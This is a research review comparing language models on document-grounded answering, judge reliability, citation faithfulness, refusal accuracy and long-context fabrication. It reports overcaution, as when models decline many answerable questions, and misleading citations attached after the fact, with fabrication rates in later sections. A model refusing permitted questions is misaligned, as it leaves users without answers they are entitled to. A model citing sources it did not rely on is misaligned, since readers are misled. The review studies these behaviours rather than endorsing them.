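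The December 2025 results cover 15 models. The table lists 11 of them, along with their scores on the suite's closed-book test of general knowledge.

| Model | Grounding v2 (%) | Closed-book knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
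| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4 mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

The 95% intervals on the grounding scores are about 2 or 3 points either way, so the order of the three models just below the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be explained by sampling error. These models are now a year old. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 was leading Kaggle's grounding board with 76.17%.

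Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite having far more factual knowledge. A firm that has tested one version of a model can't assume the next one will be as faithful to the documents.

A model's knowledge is also a poor predictor of its faithfulness to the documents. GPT-5 mini had the least knowledge of these models but scored 22 points higher on faithfulness than o3, which had more than three times as much. o3 may have scored lower partly because it adds true facts from memory, but o4 mini did even worse with much less knowledge to add.

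### How often the judges are wrong

The margins of 2 or 3 points account only for chance differences in which prompts were included in the test, not for mistakes by the judges, which are probably a bigger problem.

Google compared candidate judges with human labels on 320 replies and chose between them by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 65.2, the best results of any combination of model and instructions that Google tried.

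People had labeled 252 of the replies as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, according to counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught (of 68) | Grounded replies wrongly failed (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Passing every reply | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

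Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the ungrounded replies. GPT-5 caught about two thirds of them but also failed more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Both had lower raw agreement than a rule that passes every reply. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge from the first version of the test, had the highest agreement of all the candidates but caught only 10 ungrounded replies. When most replies are grounded, a judge can get high agreement by passing nearly all of them, so anyone assessing a judge should check what share of the ungrounded replies it catches.

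These error rates distort the scores in a way that one can estimate. Let *t* be the true share of a model's replies that are grounded, *s* the share of grounded replies that the judges pass, and *f* the share of ungrounded replies that they pass by mistake. The measured score, before any disqualification, is then:

*m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Averaged over the two judges, *s* is about 0.78 and *f* about 0.42. If those rates held for every model, a perfectly faithful model would score 78%, close to GPT-5.2's 76%, and a model whose every reply contained something ungrounded would score 42%. A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as less than 4 points.

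The rates can't be quite the same for every model, though. o3 and o4 mini score below 42%, so either the judges were stricter with their replies, or many of those replies were disqualified for evading the request, or both. The ranking is probably right at the two ends of the table but unreliable in the middle, where a few points separate the models.

Changing the judges also changes the scores. When the first version came out in December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A year later, the best score on the same prompts was 74.2%. The drop doesn't mean models got worse. When used to judge the 320 test replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old instructions passed 96% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% and GPT-5 passed 64%. Faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge with the same instructions.

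The instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. For the first version, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions on each of three judge models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 73% of the ungrounded replies when it judged each reply as a whole, but only 21% when it checked one span, or stretch of text, at a time. The same change lowered the pass rate from 94% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 79% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is fairly direct evidence for checking claims separately, but doing so also made Claude wrongly fail more of the grounded replies, 22% compared with 7% when it judged them whole.

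The check for evasive replies is no more reliable. In the first version, the three judges scored a macro-F1 between 55 and 61 on 450 human-labeled replies. Jacovi and colleagues therefore disqualified a reply only if all three judges marked it as evasive.

Judges may also score their own output too highly. The second version uses two judges instead of three, and both are among the models tested, where they ranked second and third. Those ranks look suspicious, especially since Gemini models took three of the top four places. But bias toward a judge's own family can't explain all the results, because o3 and o4 mini did badly despite coming from the same company as GPT-5. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a judge unrelated to any of the models under test.

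Nearly all automatic checkers do poorly on hard cases. *FaithBench* (2025) collected summaries from 10 models, choosing ones on which popular detectors had disagreed, and had human experts label them. Most detectors were right about half the time. They do better in everyday use, which includes the cases on which detectors agree. But two good models may well differ mainly in the hard cases, where this low accuracy makes a judge's verdict nearly useless. Someone comparing two models on a few hundred replies should label perhaps a hundred by hand, some from each model, and work out *s* and *f* for each model separately.

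### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023. It asks each model to summarize the same articles, one at a time. The prompt tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. It also includes a fixed sentence for the model to use if it declines because the text is unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient.

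Vectara replaced its old set of 1,000 articles in late 2025 because the leading models' scores had bunched together at the top. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sports. About half are difficult, such as a page from a technical manual on how the voltage at a chip's pins determines the order in which a device tries to start up.

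The scoring uses a classifier called HHEM instead of a language model with instructions. HHEM takes the article and the summary and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, its word for a summary that isn't consistent with the article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5, so this measure too treats each summary as all-or-nothing.

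A classifier takes little compute to run and has no answers of its own to favor. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that version 2.1 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, though both are old models by now. On the summaries in *RAGTruth*, Vectara found that its commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated ones at every article length, while the free HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%. Anyone who repeats the test with the free version will therefore get hallucination rates that are too low. Vectara was also testing its own product, and its results cover only missed hallucinations, not how often HHEM wrongly flags a good summary.

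Models scored much worse on the new articles than on the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. All of these are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they reply.

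It isn't clear what the reasoning models did wrong. They may have invented details, but they may also have added true background, such as the full name of an agency that the article gives only as initials, or drawn a sensible conclusion that the article leaves to the reader. HHEM compares the summary only with the article, so it can't separate these cases, and the published rates don't either. The prompt forbids all of them, so a high rate shows that a model tends to go beyond the text against instructions, but not that its additions are false. That difference matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know whether the summary will mislead, though hardly at all to a law firm that needs to trace every sentence to a document.

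HHEM may also flag summaries that the documents do support. These false alarms can't be common for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, since HHEM flagged only 3.3% of its summaries in total, but a model that rephrases more freely might trigger more of them.

Other tests don't show a consistent weakness in reasoning models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates measured by a language-model judge, which is given examples of hallucinations that people marked in other models' replies about the same article. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%), had lower rates than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o (15.9%), Llama 3.3 70B (16.4%) and Qwen2.5 72B (20.7%). Reasoning models also varied on FACTS Grounding, where GPT-5 came near the top and o3 near the bottom. These tests use different articles, tasks and judges, any of which could explain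 the disagreement. The evidence is far too limited to support a general rule that reasoning makes models less faithful.

An evaluator can find out whether a model's unsupported claims are true by reading its flagged summaries and looking up each claim. Articles about invented people and companies also help, because the model has no true background to add about them.

### Hallucination rate and answer rate

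Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. Vectara also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarized.

Two hypothetical models are equally skilled. Each hallucinates in 2% of its summaries of easy articles and 12% of its summaries of hard ones. The test has 500 articles of each kind. The first model summarizes all 1,000 and hallucinates in 10 + 60 = 70 summaries, a rate of 7%. The second declines 400 of the hard articles and hallucinates in 10 + 12 = 22 of the remaining 600, a rate of 3.7%. The second model looks almost twice as faithful, but it has produced only 578 summaries without hallucinations, compared with 930 from the first.

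Vectara limits this effect in its chart of the 25 best models by including only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. Even so, a model with an answer rate of 95% and a hallucination rate of 3.3% would have a rate of 8.1% on the full set if it hallucinated on every article it had declined. This worst case is unlikely, but it is a reason to ignore differences of a point or two between models with different answer rates. A fairer comparison uses only the articles that both models summarized, or counts sound summaries as a share of all articles.

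### Whether citations can be trusted

Many RAG systems attach citations, so that a reader can check each statement against its source. Evaluators usually score them in two ways, which Wallat and colleagues describe:

citation precision = citations whose passage supports the statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements

Suppose the assistant at Brindle's cited passage 1 for the 30 days and the receipt, passage 2 for the card and the five working days, and nothing for the sentence about the law. Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. The answer makes five claims, and only those two have a supporting citation, so recall is 40%.

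A model can raise its citation precision by adding citations that nobody needs. Wallat and colleagues show an example in which the user asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has five citations, all attached to the word "novel" or to the title, which was already in the question. There is no citation for "three months", the fact the user asked for, so the reader couldn't check it even if all five citations were correct.

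A correct citation also doesn't necessarily show where the answer came from. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a faithful citation as one to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the faithfulness of an answer, which requires only that the support exists. Some systems can't produce faithful citations because they write the whole answer before searching for sources.

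A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to verify a statement, even if the model didn't base the statement on the cited document. Whether the model relied on the document matters when the document changes. If the model gave the 30 days from memory and added the citation to the returns page afterwards, it may still answer "30 days" once the shop has changed the page to 14.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tighter controls. The model answered questions from five passages and had to end every sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from one sentence of an answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, left the original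 source in place, and ran the same prompt again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on questions with web passages from *RAGTruth*. The model never cited those passages for those claims when the pasted words were absent, so the words must have caused the change.

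A variant of the experiment shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. With nothing pasted in, the figure was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the answer already cited. With the words pasted in, it was 79% to 90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control.

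The 57% from Wallat and colleagues shouldn't serve as a general estimate, because it had no such control and came from a different model and a different way of counting. The one-in-seven figure is better supported, but it comes from a single small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment shows that matching words can decide which passage a model cites, but it doesn't prove that the answer itself came from memory.

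Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Two stayed close to its overall rates, and the third was slightly worse. The test could have missed a change of a few points but would very probably have detected one of 7 points or more.

An evaluator can test more directly whether an answer depends on its cited source by changing the cited fact, as in the kettle example, where the refund period became 3 days. Making a few dozen such edits to the same passages for every model would show which models' answers change with the passages they cite.

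## Which models refuse and whether they refuse the right questions

Faithfulness scores cover only the answers a model gives, and models differ widely in which questions they answer. The most useful comparisons measure, in the same test, how often a model refuses when the documents contain the answer and how often it answers when they don't.

### Wrong answers from insufficient context

In 2024, Joren and colleagues tested the leading models of the time on questions from three public test sets, with up to 6,000 tokens of context per question. In one set, Musique, each question combines two to four facts, and the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

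When the retrieved documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by guessing. Otherwise, they gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more of these questions than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but also answered fewer correctly. Even when the documents did contain enough information, the models usually gave more wrong answers than refusals.

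Adding documents made the models decline less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. But these percentages cover all the questions, including those the documents did answer, so part of the fall is the intended effect of retrieval. Gemini's 100% also looks more like a reaction to the prompt than a measure of its knowledge. The wrong answers models gave when the documents were insufficient are better evidence of overconfidence than the fall in abstention.

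### Noticing a defect and naming it

In 2025, Muhamed and colleagues measured both refusal errors for more than 30 models. Of the items they edited, only those with the lightest edits are still answerable. Besides the 1,600 single-document items, they made 1,506 multi-document items with questions from GaRAGe, a dataset of questions with web documents.

On single documents, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, which requires the right refusal code, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Missed refusals rose sharply. The two sets also differ in their questions, sources and mix of defects, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

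GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single documents, but it declined more than 60% of the answerable items. It had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit, so a small change that left the answer in place caused these refusals.

Its refusal F1 still looks good. About two thirds of the items are unanswerable, so these error rates give an F1 of about 85% at most, compared with 80% for a model that declined every item.

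GPT-4o was also poor at naming defects, choosing the right code only 54.1% of the time. The models in general overused the code for missing information, which made up 25% of all their responses but was right for only about 11% of the items. They often chose it when the passage was ambiguous or had the wrong level of detail.

How much this matters depends on the defect. A passage with two people's salaries doesn't contain the city's average income, and telling the user that the information is missing is mostly enough. A user whose documents contradict each other needs to know about the contradiction, because otherwise they may look for another document instead of correcting one they have.

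Asking the models how confident they were didn't help much. They gave the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were right.

Claude 4 Sonnet's lead calls for some caution because the model was one of the four that wrote the edits and had to approve every one. The test therefore contains only defects it had already recognized. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage, so comparisons among these three are fairer than comparisons with models that took no part. Claude 4 Sonnet also judged the single-document answers, but this probably had little effect on its refusal score, which depends on matching a code.

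Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. In the Qwen 1.5 family, the share of correct answers rose from 13.0% with 4 billion parameters to 56.1% with 7 billion, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model had about three times the refusal accuracy of the smaller one but slightly lower answer accuracy. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to reason before replying raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. The training method had a clearer effect on refusal accuracy than model size or added reasoning.

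### The trade-off between the two errors

On the single-document set, models with lower over-refusal rates usually had higher missed-refusal rates (correlation of −0.78).

We can think of each model as having a threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it answers. Raising the threshold prevents some missed refusals and causes some over-refusals. But models also differ in how well they tell sufficient from insufficient evidence, and a model that is better at this can make fewer errors of both kinds. A correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates allows for such differences, since about 39% of the variation in one rate (1 − 0.78²) has no linear relation to the other.

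A simple way to separate skill from caution is to subtract the share of answerable questions a model declines from the share of unanswerable questions it declines. The gap is 100 points for a perfect model and 0 for one that declines at random, however often it does so. GPT-4o's gap on the single-document items was less than 36 points.

Itai and colleagues published both rates for 15 models, in Japanese and in English. A model should abstain on 60 of the questions: 54 whose evidence the researchers removed, three with contradictory passages, and three with passages that break off too early. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

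| Model | Unanswerable declined, of 60 (Japanese / English) | Answerable declined, of 54 (Japanese / English) | Gap in points (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 / 58 | 8 / 20 | 80 / 60 |
| GPT-5 | 54 / 56 | 2 / 5 | 86 / 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 / 53 | 0 / 5 | 80 / 79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47 / 52 | 2 / 1 | 75 / 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 / 50 | 11 / 12 | 40 / 61 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at abstaining, with 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English. It also had the highest over-refusal rate on average across the two languages and in English, where it was 37.0%. In Japanese its rate was 14.8%, lower than those of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

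GPT-5 had a much lower over-refusal rate than Claude and was only slightly worse at refusing when it should. In English, it answered 15 more of the answerable questions (though not necessarily correctly) and missed two more refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined as few answerable questions as GPT-5 in English and none in Japanese, but it missed more refusals. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures in both languages. Itai and colleagues think small models like this one decline answerable questions because they can't do the reasoning.

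With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for 58 refusals out of 60 is about 89% to 99%, and for 53 it is 78% to 94%, so the English abstention scores don't clearly separate Claude from Gemini or GPT-5. The intervals for over-refusal in Japanese (8 questions against 2) also overlap. GPT-5 may also have had a slight advantage because it helped write the questions and translated them into English.

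Claude over-refused 8 of the Japanese questions and 20 of their English translations, a difference that is harder to explain as chance. Even if the two groups had no question in common, 28 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly less than 4% of the time. Claude may be more cautious in English, or the translation may have made the evidence look weaker. Either way, a team that serves customers in two languages should measure over-refusal in both.

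### Newer models

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The documents are pages from the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, and they contain the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about things added to the wiki after that date, such as copper horse armor. The models could use their own knowledge as well as the five passages the retriever found, so declining was right only when neither supplied the answer. When tested without documents, the models showed no sign of having learned the newer pages in training.

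One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The newer pages give 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Given the old pages, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial and don't count it as a refusal, because a model with only old information has no basis for saying that the item doesn't exist now.

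The table gives both error rates for some of the models. Missed refusals include premise denials, and "thinking" means the model reasoned at length before replying.

| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Missed refusal (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 4.3 | 16.7 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 26.3 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 4.0 | 26.3 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 29.7 | 68 |
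| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 21.3 | 12.3 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.9 | 28.7 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.6 | 40.0 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4 | 67.0 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.1 | 84.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.6 | 87.0 | 12 |

Most of these models erred more often by answering than by refusing. They refused few answerable questions, and some of those refusals were correct, because for 9% of the answerable questions the retriever failed to find the passage the question came from.

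Gemini 2.5 Flash refused less readily with thinking on, but its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones changed little. With thinking off, it answered the fewest unanswerable questions of any model but declined about a fifth of the answerable ones. With thinking on, it declined far fewer answerable questions but answered twice as many unanswerable ones. The gap between its refusal rates on the two kinds of question stayed nearly the same.

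Gemma 4 31B's lead is less certain than it looks. Thakur and colleagues used the same model to check whether the old pages answered each question, and kept only the questions where its answer matched the intended label. The test therefore probably favors Gemma's own standard for what counts as enough evidence.

As in the older study of model size, larger models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at recognizing what they didn't know. Newer models were not significantly better at this either.

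Retrieval had the opposite effect from the one Joren and colleagues found in 2024. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without documents and on 56.4% with them, and they also attempted more of the answerable ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including many that the documents answered, whereas the rise here is only on questions that the documents don't answer. Documents may also help a model notice that an answer is missing, for example when they list every kind of horse armor and copper isn't among them.

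Letting models ask for up to two more rounds of passages undid some of the gain. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, at first declined to list the types of a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube and described that creature as if the two were the same.

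### When the model does the searching

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 questions that each need two to five steps of reasoning. One step in each question has a flaw: a false premise, a fact that nobody knows, or a missing detail without which the question has no single answer. The models could run up to eight searches, and the prompt didn't mention declining to answer.

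The comparison is limited because each model chose its own searches, so the models didn't all receive the same passages. The results also don't include an over-refusal rate, because every question is flawed.

| Model | Declined for the right reason (%) | Answered anyway (%) | Used up its searches without a reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
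| GPT-5.4 | 25.2 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 recognized about the same share of flawed questions. GPT-5.4 answered nearly all the rest, while Claude often kept searching until it ran out of attempts. Qwen3.6-27B gave the fewest unsupported answers of the ten models only because more than half of its runs ended with no reply. A scoring program that counts empty replies as refusals would give it a score of about 71% and rank it far above Qwen3.5-397B.

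The position of the flaw affected every model's results. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave a proper refusal on 36.9% of questions with the flaw in the last step, 22.2% with it in the first step and 11.7% with it in the middle. Xie and colleagues think the later steps make an early flaw harder to see because they give the model something plausible to work on. All ten models did best on questions with false premises and worst on questions with missing details, where none scored above 11.6%. When a question could refer to several things, the models tended to pick one and carry on.

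When models refused to answer, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time, depending on the model. They did poorly at naming defects in the earlier test, and the difference in format probably explains much of the gap. Explaining a problem in one's own words is easier than choosing among six codes with overlapping meanings.

Searching reduced correct refusals for nine of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the nine, correctly refused 39.6% of the questions when it did not search. Together with the Sulfur Cube case, this suggests that a system that keeps looking for evidence will eventually find something that resembles it.

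### Office questions and false premises

*EnterpriseRAG* tests 13 models on questions from the logs of working RAG systems in fields such as energy, law and finance. Each question comes with long instructions on the assistant's role, the format of the answer and the use of sources. For 227 of the questions, the documents are on the topic but don't contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 42.7% of these, more than any other model, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6%. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, so they don't show how often Claude also declined questions that the documents did answer.

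Claude Opus 4.5 was much less reliable at flagging contradictions. It flagged the conflict in 26.9% of 309 items with contradictory passages, ranking tenth of the 13 models. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first with 44.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 25.9%. It had flagged all three contradictions in Itai and colleagues' test, but three items are far too few to establish a strength.

Besides contradictions in the documents, models can face false premises in the question. Do and colleagues made 200 false-premise questions by changing a detail such as a surname or a date. The prompt listed "False premise question" as a possible reply. When given documents, GPT-5 recognized 50.5% of these questions and GPT-5 mini 35%, but GPT-4.1 recognized only 2.8%. On ordinary one-step questions, GPT-4.1 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 (82.5% against 83.5%), so testing only those questions would not have revealed the gap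 in recognizing false premises.

Do and colleagues also compared cases in which the retriever found all the needed documents with cases in which it didn't.

| Model | All documents found: declined (%) | Some missing: declined (%) | Some missing: answered wrongly (%) | Some missing: answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 52.0 | 18.3 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 26.5 | 18.1 | 55.4 |
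| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 33.3 |

When documents were missing, Llama 3.3 70B declined to answer twice as often as GPT-5, but the two gave wrong answers equally often. GPT-5 could probably answer more of the questions correctly from memory, so it had less need to decline. This is an advantage only if the system allows answers from memory.

### Why the rankings disagree

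The studies differ in almost everything that affects a refusal rate.

| Study | What the prompt offered | Why the questions had no answer | What counted as a right refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues | An answer or one of six refusal codes | An edit introduced a defect | The matching code |
| Itai and colleagues | An answer from the context, or a statement that it lacks the evidence | Nearly always, the evidence was absent | A reply that agrees with the reference answer |
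| Thakur and colleagues | An answer from the context or memory, or an abstention | The facts were newer than the documents | An admission of not knowing, without a premise denial |
| Xie and colleagues | No mention of declining | One step of the question had a flaw | A reply that identifies the flaw |
| *EnterpriseRAG* | Many instructions, only some about missing evidence | The documents were on the topic but incomplete | A statement that the model can't answer |
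| Do and colleagues | "I don't know" or "False premise question" | A detail in the question was false | Recognition of the false premise |

The prompt alone can make a model refuse much more often. Thakur and colleagues ran a sample of their own *Minecraft* questions with a prompt from Muhamed and colleagues that restricts the model to the context. Six models in nine configurations refused 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they refused only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

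The size of this effect comes partly from the design. Each question came with a single passage, which was the wrong one for more than half of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the restriction had to decline many of them. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4o's over-refusal rate of 60% may not be a fixed trait. In the 2024 study, where the prompt did not list refusals to choose from, GPT-4o declined 31.2% of all questions with documents, compared with 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

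Scoring rules probably explain much of the disagreement about Qwen3.5. The largest Qwen3.5 model (397 billion parameters) came first among the ten models that did their own searching, while the smaller ones (at most 122 billion) came near the bottom on the *Minecraft* questions. Qwen3.5 models often deny that something in the question exists. This was an error on the *Minecraft* questions, where the thing did exist, but 486 of the 889 flawed questions have a false premise that a model should deny. The difference in model size may also explain part of the disagreement.

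The effect of thinking on refusal varies by model. It raised refusal accuracy by less than a point for Claude 4 Sonnet. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B declined correctly 18.1 points more often than the standard version. On the *Minecraft* questions with documents, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average in seven other models.

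### Whether caution runs in families

OpenAI's models are hard to call cautious as a family, because they neither decline more than their rivals across different tests nor stay close to one another on the same test. On the *Minecraft* questions, GPT-4.1 mini failed to refuse 67.0% of the questions it should have refused, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano failed on 40.0%. On false premises, GPT-5 did 18 times as well as GPT-4.1. Changing a single setting moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from the most cautious model on the *Minecraft* questions to a fairly ordinary one. In the test by Itai and colleagues, it declined only 6.5% of the answerable questions on average, a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4's rate.

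The evidence for a cautious model family is strongest for Anthropic's Claude. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than its rivals when the context was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained the most in the Japanese and English tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained the most on the office questions. Because these results cover three models and three sets of questions, they are fairly good evidence that Claude models tend to decline when the documents lack the answer.

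The results on contradictions show that the tendency doesn't extend to every kind of defect. It may also be weaker in newer models, since Claude Sonnet 5 came only third of ten on the flawed multi-step questions, though it was second without search. It is unclear whether newer Claude models still decline as many answerable questions as Claude Sonnet 4 did in English, because the refusal scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 5 come only from questions they should have declined.

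## When the documents are long, cluttered or sensitive

Even when the answer stays in the context, a model can behave differently if the context gets longer, the passages come in a different order, or one of them contains something harmful. Two models that do equally well on a few clean paragraphs can differ a lot under these conditions.

### Fabrication in long contexts

Roig used RIKER, which generates documents from known facts, to test 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The contexts were 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens long, and the whole study used 172 billion tokens. The fabrication rate is the share of questions about things that aren't in the documents that a model answered anyway, not the share of all its answers that are invented.

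At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%. The median model fabricated about 25% of the time, and the worst, Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 78%. These and the fabrication rates in the table are each model's best result across the temperatures and hardware tested, so users should expect somewhat higher rates.

| Model | Facts found at 32K (%) | Fabrication at 32K (%) | At 128K (%) | At 200K (%) |
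|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1 | 26.5 | 30.6 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 49.5 | 56.7 | Not tested |

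Roig tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and all of them fabricated more than 10% of the time. The other models don't support that length. Five models had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, but only one of them, Qwen3 Next, was in the longest test, so we don't know how the other four would do with 200,000 tokens. The result also doesn't cover commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and the models tested are about a year old.

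Results at one prompt length don't reliably predict results at another. GLM 4.6 did as well as Qwen3 Next at 32,000 tokens but fabricated nearly seven times as often at 200,000. GLM 4.7's fabrication rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% at 128,000 tokens, then rose to 46.7%. A team that plans to paste whole contracts into the prompt needs to test with whole contracts. Testing at these lengths is unnecessary for a shop's chatbot that reads only three short passages.

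Finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate skills. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found about the same share of the facts in the documents, but Llama fabricated almost 15 times as often. Roig calls the two skills weakly correlated, which seems to understate the link. Across the 35 models, the published results at 32,000 tokens give a correlation of about −0.7 between facts found and fabrication, mainly because the weakest models are bad at both. But among the models that find more than 90% of the facts, fabrication ranges from 1% to 50%, and a test with only answerable questions would not show that difference.

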